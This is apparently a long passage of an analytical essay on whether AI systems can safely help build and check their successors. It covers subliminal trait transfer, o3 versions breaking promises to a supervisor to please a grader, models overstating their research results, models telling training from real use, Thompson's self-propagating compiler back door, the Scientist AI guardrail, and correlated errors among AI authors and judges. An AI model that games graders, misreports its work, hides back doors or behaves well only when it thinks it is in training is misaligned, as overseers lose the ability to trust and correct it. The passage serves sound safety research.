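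Other results differ on how strict the condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between the Qwen and OLMo model families. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found weak transfer between small models even when their architectures differed. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median increase among that 97% was 35 percentage points. When the architectures differed, 14% did, and their median increase was 2.5 points.

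A teacher model can pass on skills as well as preferences to a student. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it write answers to a general set of instructions. After training on those answers, a student with the same base model raised its letter-counting score from about 27% to 60%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a comparison student.

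Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, and it usually disappeared when the student saw different background instructions during the test. But Tang and colleagues saw it in a small model after retraining all the weights. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary prose, even after researchers filtered the prose. Developers therefore can't rely on fragility alone to stop subliminal learning.

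A world model that only people and a verifier read can't pass on a trait this way, because nobody trains an AI on it. But bootstrapping plans often train new systems on the output of old ones, and in Szegedy's loop both models learn from their own successes. The proof checker confirms that each proof is valid, but the choice among valid proofs could still pass on a trait, much as Christiano's genie could have hidden a message in a valid proof. This is speculative, since the experiments above used numbers and ordinary text, not proofs.

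Developers could reduce the risk by starting from a different base model at each step, but they would then have less evidence about each new system, because much of what they had learned about the old one might not apply. They also can't count on inspecting the data to catch problems. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that AI-written training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

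### Pleasing the grader and overstating results

The first system in a chain might also behave well in tests for the wrong reason. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated program, scores a model's output, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell which of the two the model has learned by watching its behaviour.

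Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and finishing the task.

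| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. If a model like this drafted the plant's world model, the draft's accuracy might depend on what the drafting model expected reviewers to reward.

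The trend is also a problem for bootstrapping, because AI companies are giving their newer models more reinforcement learning. These versions of o3 were unfinished, and safety training might have removed the tendency. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only teach a model what graders want in particular situations, in which case it would pass the next test without having become trustworthy.

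Research reports offer more direct evidence of how honest current models are. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, developed by human researchers, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the improvement the human technique had produced, and their write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

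Epoch AI could see how far the models had fallen short because it could compare them with the human result, but the town's chemists have nothing to compare a list of reactions with.

### Ten steps at 99%

Suppose each system in a chain has a 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten steps in a row go well is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. After 69 steps it is about 50%. For a 99% chance over ten steps, each step would need to be about 99.9% reliable.

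This assumes that later steps are as reliable as earlier ones. The o3 experiment and the difficulty of checking increasingly capable systems give some reason to doubt that. If reliability fell by one percentage point per step, from 99% at the first to 90% at the tenth, the chance that all ten steps would succeed would be about 57%.

Inherited faults can make the calculation unreliable, because each system in a bootstrapping plan helps to estimate the reliability of the next. If the first system has a blind spot and its successors inherit it, every estimate in the chain may be too high. If the estimates are right, related failures are less of a problem. Ten steps that each have a 1% chance of failing can't have more than a 10% chance of failing overall, even if the failures are related. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would have a 99% chance of success, which is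 better than if they failed independently.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the first system has a serious fault that it will pass on, and ten later reviews find nothing. If each review had an independent one in two chance of detecting the fault, the probability that the fault exists falls to about 1 in 19,000. If all the reviewers inherited an inability to detect it, the probability stays at 5%, no matter how many reviews they complete. Ken Thompson's compiler attack, in which a compiler secretly copies a back door into later versions of itself, shows how someone could create such a fault deliberately.

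Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem with evidence in general. They imagine ten research papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming. Together the papers look convincing, but if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how agents behave, they could all be wrong. Which papers would fail together can also change. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that relied on agents being unable to do this becomes unreliable at once.

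People might find more inherited faults if they had more time between steps. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). According to Gould and Bostock, the wait would last 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

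Gould and Bostock got their figure of 126 days from an existing forecasting model. The delay is short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use. The wait therefore does little to slow progress, but relying on the older model suits bootstrapping, because people have had longer to study it. How much the wait helps also depends on what they can test during it. A 90-day test at the plant that began in November would end in February, too early in the year to reveal the missing reaction.

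## Scientist AI: trying to build a model-writer with no goals of its own

Bootstrapping works only if people can trust the first system in the chain, and the evidence that current models can be trusted is mixed at best. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper that named guaranteed safe AI, wants to build a system called Scientist AI that has no motive to deceive anyone. It would explain and predict events without preferring one outcome to another. The proposal resembles Karnofsky's adviser with no goals, but includes a detailed account of how to train the system. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop it. The governments of Canada and Germany have given LawZero CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

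### Weighing rival theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide the system into a world model, which proposes theories of cause and effect, and an inference machine, which answers questions using those theories. At the water-treatment plant, it would offer several rival models of the river with a probability for each. The method has five steps:

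1. Each theory T starts with a prior probability, P(T). Shorter theories start higher, and each extra bit needed to write a theory down roughly halves its prior.
2. The data D change these probabilities by Bayes' rule, P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) / P(D). A theory gains if it made the data likely. The result, P(T | D), is called the posterior.
3. To answer a question, the system averages the theories' answers, weighting each theory by its posterior.
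4. There are far too many theories to list, so developers train a neural network to estimate this average directly. Much of its training data can come from simulations that the world model generates.
5. When an AI agent proposes an action, the system estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

Ordinary training often settles on one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. The posterior keeps all of them, so if one of two equally good explanations predicts poison, the estimated risk reflects that prediction.

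*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that agency requires intelligence, goals and the ability to act. It proposes a highly intelligent system that could be trusted because it would have no goals and little ability to act. The prior and the data fix one correct probability, the posterior, for every question, so a system that reports it has no choice to make and nothing to gain by lying. Christiano's questions also had unique answers, but he had a program that could check them, whereas nobody can compute the posterior to check the network's report.

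### Why the cautious rule uses the worst plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of different theories that all fit the data. One is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions could hide a danger that the right theory predicts, whereas relying on the most alarming prediction can never understate the danger.

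Suppose the plant's controller proposes a dosing schedule for August, and the engineers will accept at most a 1% chance of harming someone. They start with three equally likely theories, and after some months of readings the probabilities are as follows:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the schedule harms someone |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful reaction | 95% | 0% |
| Weak reaction | 4% | 0.5% |
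| Strong reaction | 1% | 50% |

The average risk is 0.04 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.52%, so a rule based on averages would allow the schedule. But if the strong reaction is real, the town has a one in two chance of poisoning someone, so a rule that uses the worst theory in the table would block it.

Such a rule needs a way to ignore absurd theories, or somebody could always find one that predicts disaster. The engineers therefore rank the theories by posterior. They keep a theory only if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If T* is the true theory and α < δ × P(T*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

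P(harm | action, T*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, T, D) among the theories T they have kept.

This works because the true theory produced the data, so the data rarely make it look very implausible. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. In the example, each prior is 1/3. For a 97% guarantee, δ is 0.03 and α must be below 0.01, say 0.009. The strong reaction, at 1%, stays on the list and blocks the schedule. If later readings cut its probability to 0.4%, it drops off. The worst theory left is then the weak reaction, under which the risk is 0.5%, so the schedule can go ahead. If the strong reaction is real, the chance that it ever drops off the list is at most 3%.

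The bound holds even if conditions change over time. Winter tests would not count against a reaction that happens only in warm water, so a theory that includes the reaction would keep its weight and could still block the schedule in August. This improves on estimating a single error rate from winter tests.

But the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only theories on the list are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The posterior will swing back and forth forever, coming close to certainty in one theory and then in the other. If no theory on the plant's list includes the missing reaction, the bound fails without warning.

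### What caution costs

In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simple game. A player chooses up to 25 times among ten slot machines, whose payouts depend on one of 1,024 equally likely hidden settings. If a payout is too high, the machine explodes and the game ends, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. The cautious rule blocked almost every move when α was close to 0, which prevented most explosions but earned little, and it allowed frequent explosions when α was close to 1. At values in between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the simple average.

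In this game, the true setting was always on the list, and the computer could compute the posterior exactly. Even so, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A theory of the real world that takes 100 bits to write down might have a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. Very far-fetched theories could then block almost anything. The engineers also can't work out how small α must be, because they don't know which theory is true. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among six open problems.

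### LawZero's 2026 safety case

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how to train the network, which they now call the Predictor, and argue that it should be safe. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

Before training, software sorts the data into facts and claims. It treats measurements, program outputs and proofs as facts, and labels everything else as something a particular source said on a particular date. If a manufacturer's leaflet calls a disinfectant harmless, the data records only that the manufacturer wrote this. The Predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why the manufacturer made it. The engineers can then ask the Predictor whether a claim is true, rather than whether people would make it.

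The second safeguard is a rule that nothing in training may reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. A system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true could likewise learn to make them come true. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of past records, so it is not rewarded for influencing the future.

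This answers much of Yudkowsky's objection that a prediction can make itself come true. Some questions still have more than one accurate answer. If the town announces a likely water shortage, residents may fill their baths and cause one, but a forecast of no shortage would also have proved correct. *Safety from Honesty* leaves the choice between such answers to the software around the Predictor, under written rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes a related design and also places the problem in that software rather than in the Predictor.

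The same software acts as a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software withholds it. The guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent. This approach is less suitable for a water plant, where doing nothing sends out untreated water. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis. The guardrail also uses averaged probabilities instead of the worst plausible theory, so the 2024 bound doesn't apply to it.

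### Does training produce the posterior?

The training objective has a single best solution, the posterior. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that the trained network would not reach it, and that nobody had shown that the methods for approximating it work at the scale of frontier AI. The 2026 paper assumes that with enough computing power the Predictor comes close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask it.

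That allows large errors on rare questions. If one question in a million is about farm run-off in warm water, the Predictor could be confidently wrong about it and still do well overall. An AI agent trying to get an action past the guardrail might learn to find such errors. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, and the 2026 paper's guarantee doesn't cover deliberately misleading questions. In reply, Bengio proposes leaving a safety margin and withholding answers when the Predictor is unsure, but this doesn't help when the Predictor is confidently wrong.

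Even the exact posterior is limited by the data. If the scientific literature rarely mentions the reaction, an honest system may give it a very low probability. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard.

### Could goals emerge anyway?

A network trained only to predict might still develop goals by accident. *Safety from Honesty* calls a Predictor dangerous if it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. The paper groups all possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective, and proves that

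probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training starts, and C limits how much training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines. The hard part is showing that R and C are small. To argue that R is tiny, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users before serious harm results. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000. They argue that C is small because training never rewards harm.

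They offer the chatbot figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But one false belief can cause thousands of mistakes at once. A Predictor that wrongly rules out the reaction will misjudge every dose on every warm day. The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The missing reaction could well be a mistake of this kind, in which case the theorem wouldn't protect the town.

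Rarity before training is also weak evidence by itself, because training finds networks that understand chemistry even though they are vanishingly rare among random ones. Bengio and colleagues partly meet this objection by comparing only Predictors that do about equally well in training. But if the easiest way to predict well involved an internal planner with its own goals, C could be large. They accept that nobody can compute R or C directly, and that experiments could show that R is too large but could not, on their own, certify that it is small.

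Scientist AI's proponents reply to the worry about a hidden planner by saying that the system can explain its answers in plain statements, whose probabilities feed into the answers. A planner would have to show up in the explanations or make many coordinated errors that training penalises. They concede that a network may hold knowledge it can't put into words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie, so people could trust it when it expresses high confidence. If he is right, the plant's engineers would get an unsure answer about the reaction instead of a false assurance, but only if the training worked.

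A 2026 experiment at LawZero gives some reason for caution. Researchers disturbed the internal signals of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could identify which sentence was affected, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used one of these disturbances, dropout, during training. A model might therefore be able to tell training from real use even when the text is identical, and one that had acquired goals could behave well only in training.

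### Who decides what counts as harm

The designers define what counts as a harmful event. Bengio and colleagues call this very difficult, and say that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that the definition needn't be perfect, because only the guardrail uses it. That is a fair argument for the Predictor, which nobody trains to pursue or avoid the event, but an agent behind the guardrail may still search for harmful actions that the definition misses.

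The definition can be in ordinary language, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to its possible meanings. This would help the plant, because "the water makes someone ill" covers the toxic by-product that the forty chemical limits left out, even if nobody lists it. The Predictor would still have to predict that the by-product forms.

Records of harm create another problem. A theory that predicts illness and a theory that predicts recorded illness fit hospital data equally well until someone tampers with the records. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI following the cautious rule could keep both theories and treat tampering as a harm, and so avoid even a first attempt at it.

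### Trusting the training method instead

Under the Scientist AI plan, people would have to trust the data, the prior, the training code and the guardrail used to build the model-writer, rather than the model-writer's motives. They can inspect all of these before the system exists, when there is no capable AI with a reason to mislead them. This makes the plan less circular than asking a finished AI to vouch for itself.

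Sorting facts from claims could reintroduce the circularity. Bengio and colleagues say what the sorting must achieve but don't provide an algorithm. People couldn't sort that much text by hand, so developers would probably use an existing language model. If that model labeled the claim "these compounds do not react" as a measurement, the Predictor would treat it as a fact, and an untrusted AI would have written part of the world model.

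As a short-term measure, Bengio and colleagues planned in 2025 to make a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. The 2026 safety case wouldn't cover that guardrail, which is the one LawZero could build soonest, because the case is for a Predictor trained from scratch. Training from scratch is partly meant to avoid the habits that language models learn from imitating people.

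## Several independent authors: lessons from compilers, duplicate programs and language models

The town could ask several authors to write world models separately and compare the results, instead of relying on one. If one AI leaves out the dangerous reaction, another may include it. This reply denies premise 4 of the circularity objection, that relying on a guarantee requires trust in its author. The town would instead rely on the authors not all having the same fault. Software engineers have long relied on the same assumption. It has held up well for compilers but much less well for programs that people or AIs write separately.

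### A back door that isn't in the source code

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a computer can run. Programmers usually build a new version of a compiler with the previous version. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how an attacker could use this to hide a back door:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, when the compiler translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret way in.
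2. The attacker makes another change, so that when the compiler translates its own source code, it adds both changes to the new compiler.
3. The attacker builds this compiler once, then deletes both changes from the source code.

The source code is now clean, but the executable is still corrupted. Anyone who uses it to compile the clean source gets another corrupted compiler, and reviewers can read every line of that source without finding anything wrong.

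*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson carried out the attack on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. Thompson had also altered the tool they would have used to inspect the executable. *Trojan horses* (LeFebvre, 1985) quotes Thompson as saying that only intent separates such a fault from an ordinary bug.

Thompson's argument about compilers is an instance of premise 4. He concluded that no amount of checking source code can make untrusted code safe to use, and suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more.

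### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer outlined a way to detect the attack in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out the method in detail, proved that it works under stated assumptions and tried it on real compilers. It needs a different compiler, T, to test the suspect one, A. In the simplest case, A's makers built it from its own source code, and the test has four steps:

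1. Use A to compile A's source code. The result should be identical to A. This confirms that the testers have the right files and settings, but a corrupted compiler can pass too.
2. Use T to compile A's source code. Call the result B.
3. Use B to compile A's source code again. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will look very different from A, because T translates source code in its own way. But if A is clean, A and B are translations of the same source code and must do the same job. Wheeler compares them to two compiled versions of a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. The executables differ, but both print 4. Similarly, when A and B both compile A's source code, they should produce identical files, and C should match A.

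If A has a back door, T won't normally put it into B, so C won't contain it and the files will differ. They can match only if T adds exactly the same back door.

T can therefore be slow, have bugs, or even contain back doors aimed at other programs. Wheeler calls it "trusted" if people have good reason to think it contains nothing that would affect this test. T also has to interpret the programming language as A's source code requires, A has to always give the same output for the same input, and the comparison must be reliable. Passing the test shows only that the executable matches the source code, so people still have to check the source code for anything malicious.

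Wheeler's first trial was on tcc, a small compiler for the language C, and the files didn't match. After much work, he traced the mismatch to two harmless-looking defects. The compiler mishandled some conversions between number formats, and it stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two bytes. When he worked around both defects, the files were identical.

Wheeler then tested two compilers for the language Lisp, one clean and one malicious. Both could reproduce themselves, and both correctly compiled a program that calculates factorials. Double-compiling produced an exact match for the clean compiler but not for the malicious one, and the differences showed that the malicious one was meant to sabotage the login program. The method also worked on GCC, a large compiler in wide commercial use, though Wheeler had to build a fresh copy for the test because the makers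 of one Linux distribution hadn't recorded enough detail for anyone to reproduce theirs.

To defeat the test, an attacker has to corrupt every compiler the defender might use as T, and each corrupted compiler must have exactly the same effect on A. The defender can repeat the test with several compilers, or write one in secret. Wheeler points out that this gives the defender an unusual advantage, since attackers normally need to find only one weak point.

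This answers Thompson, but it works less well against the circularity objection because world models aren't like executables. A's source code fixes exactly what a clean executable should contain, so the comparison can look for an exact match. That avoids having to judge whether two different executables do the same thing, which Wheeler says is very difficult. The town has no source code for the river. Two honest AIs would almost certainly write different world models, so a mismatch wouldn't show that either was at fault. T can also be simple, because it only has to compile one program, whereas a second author of the world model would need to know about as much chemistry as the first.

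### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

N-version programming comes closer to the town's situation. Several people or teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Its early supporters expected a large gain in reliability because they assumed the versions would fail independently, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely.

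*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), tested that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so the researchers could fix them. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

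Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers used a different set for each program, since a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had already tested heavily.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. The number of joint failures was about 100 standard deviations above the number expected under independence, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

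The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as 0. One program failed 37 times because of this, and another failed on all of those inputs and many more.

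The forgotten case is much like the plant's missing reaction, since both are gaps in a list of possibilities. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either mistake. Varied backgrounds didn't prevent shared mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several mistakes that others also made.

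### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students blamed the result on the way the experiment was run. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming too casual. In their own experiment, six teams had followed stricter rules and removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted for use. Only one pair of those faults was identical.

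*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argued that counting identical faults was irrelevant, because a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. It found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led team had tested this with 20 programs from four universities, using methods close to UCLA's, and had also rejected independence.

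Knight and Leveson had the stronger case, but they had never claimed that extra versions were useless. When they grouped their programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average failure rate fell from 700 to about 40 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about one in a million. The town might likewise get a much better world model from three authors than from one, and still be far too confident in it.

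### One in a million, or one in a thousand

Dalrymple and colleagues give the calculation that makes redundancy attractive. If two components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². One of their examples is a self-driving car that uses cameras, radar and lasers to detect objects.

Suppose each of three authors misses any given hazard in the river 1% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each author's misses have a cause that affects all the authors, such as an error in a standard textbook. For k authors who each miss a hazard with probability p, of which a share β comes from the common cause,

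P(all miss the hazard) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^k.

With p = 0.01, β = 0.1 and k = 3, this is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about one in a thousand.

| Number of authors | Chance that all miss a hazard, if independent | Chance if a tenth of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

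If the river has 1,000 possible hazards, three authors with this common cause will, on average, all miss the same one. Hiring seven more authors would hardly change that, but removing half of the common causes would halve the number of hazards that everyone misses.

The common cause can be the problem itself, rather than anything the authors share. Suppose 2% of hazards are obscure, each author has an even chance of missing an obscure one, and nobody misses the others. Each author still misses 1% of hazards overall. Even if the authors have nothing to do with one another, all three miss a hazard with probability 0.02 × 0.5³, or one in 400. To explain their results, Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. A reaction that scientists rarely write about is hard for every author who learns chemistry by reading.

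The town could measure how often its authors miss the same hazards by testing them on known reactions. But to be 95% confident that all three miss the same hazard less than once in a million, it would need about three million known hazards with no joint misses. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about N-version programming. They found that no feasible experiment can show that separate versions fail independently when software must be extremely reliable, and that the other arguments for assuming independence are too weak.

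### Language models make many of the same mistakes

AI has made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with N-version programming again. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) tested Knight and Leveson's question, whether separately written programs fail independently, on programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved only 43% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. When one model wrote the whole group, the figure fell below 30%.

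Even when models come from different companies, they tend to give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and checked how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
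|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did models with the same basic design. But a Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design.

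Comparing the models with random guessing isn't entirely fair, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But the town needs its authors to make different mistakes, so the reason for the similarity matters little. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Similarly, if one model overlooks a reaction, the others may be likely to overlook it too.

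### AI judges prefer models like themselves

The town might use one AI to write the model and a different one to review it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether reviewers favour models that resemble them. They measured similarity with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models would show, given their accuracy. This adjustment matters because two good models agree often just by being right. If each is right 90% of the time, they are both right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. A κ of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also takes account of how confident each model was in each possible answer.

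Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself. The average correlation between score and similarity was 0.84, partly because better models were also more like the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

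In Kim and colleagues' account of how this happens, a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Similarly, a reviewer with no information about the plant's missing reaction would approve a world model that omits it.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This trend is a problem for a plan that would use the most capable authors available. Another result is more encouraging for bootstrapping. When a weak model trained a stronger one, the stronger model gained more if the two had started with different strengths. Mixing different kinds of AI therefore helps, but it may become harder as AI improves.

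### How many judges a panel is really worth

With a panel of n judges, the effective number of independent judges is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is 0, every judge counts in full. If ρ is 1, the whole panel is worth one judge.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
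| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

The effective number of judges can't exceed 1/ρ, however many the town adds. At a correlation of 0.36, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. All nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, so a unanimous panel didn't guarantee a correct answer. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

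Asking the same AI in a different way adds little. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges' errors were still correlated when the judges differed in model family, the wording of the request or the random numbers used in training. In *SynthAVE*, where judges checked product data for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Using a different family helped more than using a different prompt. The panel also did better than any of its members, so a panel is worth having as long as the town doesn't treat each member's judgment as independent evidence.

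### Comparing models that use different concepts

Suppose the town commissions world models from three AIs. One model tracks every compound separately, while another tracks broad groups, such as everything that forms when disinfectant meets organic matter. The grouped model doesn't list the toxic by-product by name, but the group's total may include it. Engineers who searched only for the name could wrongly conclude that the model omits the by-product.

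The engineers could avoid the problem by comparing only what goes into each model and what comes out. Every model has to accept the same river conditions and doses, and to predict some of the same readings at the outlet. The engineers can run all three for a warm August and compare the predicted disinfectant levels. But this checks only the quantities they choose to compare, and they have not included the by-product.

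For a fuller comparison, somebody has to write a translation that assigns each compound to a group. Proof software can then check whether the grouped model allows everything the detailed model allows. The translation becomes part of the trusted base, because a mistake in it could make the two models seem to agree when they don't.

Giving every author the same list of terms is the simplest way to make their models comparable, but it removes much of the reason for having several authors. Knight and Leveson made this criticism of the UCLA experiment. The researchers had specified many of the algorithms and intermediate results in advance so that the computer could compare results partway through each calculation, which left the programmers less room to differ. If the town gives all three AIs its list of forty chemicals, the three models will be easy to compare, but they may all lack the by-product.

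Specifications can also have more than one author. Knight and Leveson cite a project in which engineers independently wrote two specifications in a formal language, used mathematics to find inconsistencies, and corrected them before anyone wrote the program. In another project, one person wrote specifications in three languages, which Knight and Leveson considered different only in form. An AI that writes the plant's model three times in three modelling languages would give the town little more than this difference in form.

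### Proving safety in every model

The town may not need to decide which model is best, because Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI allows a set of world models. The verifier could prove that the plant's controller is safe in each of them. If at least one is a sound over-approximation of the plant, and the specification is right, the controller is safe even if nobody knows which model is sound.

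Requiring a proof to hold in every author's model is much better than a majority vote for finding omissions. If one AI includes the reaction and two leave it out, a vote would discard it, but the proof would have to account for it. However, any one author can block a useful controller by writing a model in which everything is dangerous. LawZero's cautious rule, which relies on the most alarming plausible theory, has the same drawback.

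The method still depends on the specification. Suppose one AI's model includes the reaction, but only another AI's specification sets a limit on the by-product. To catch the problem, the verifier has to test every specification against every model, which means nine proofs for three models and three specifications. The limit and the model also have to refer to the same substance, so the translation between their terms matters here too.

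### What to do when the authors disagree

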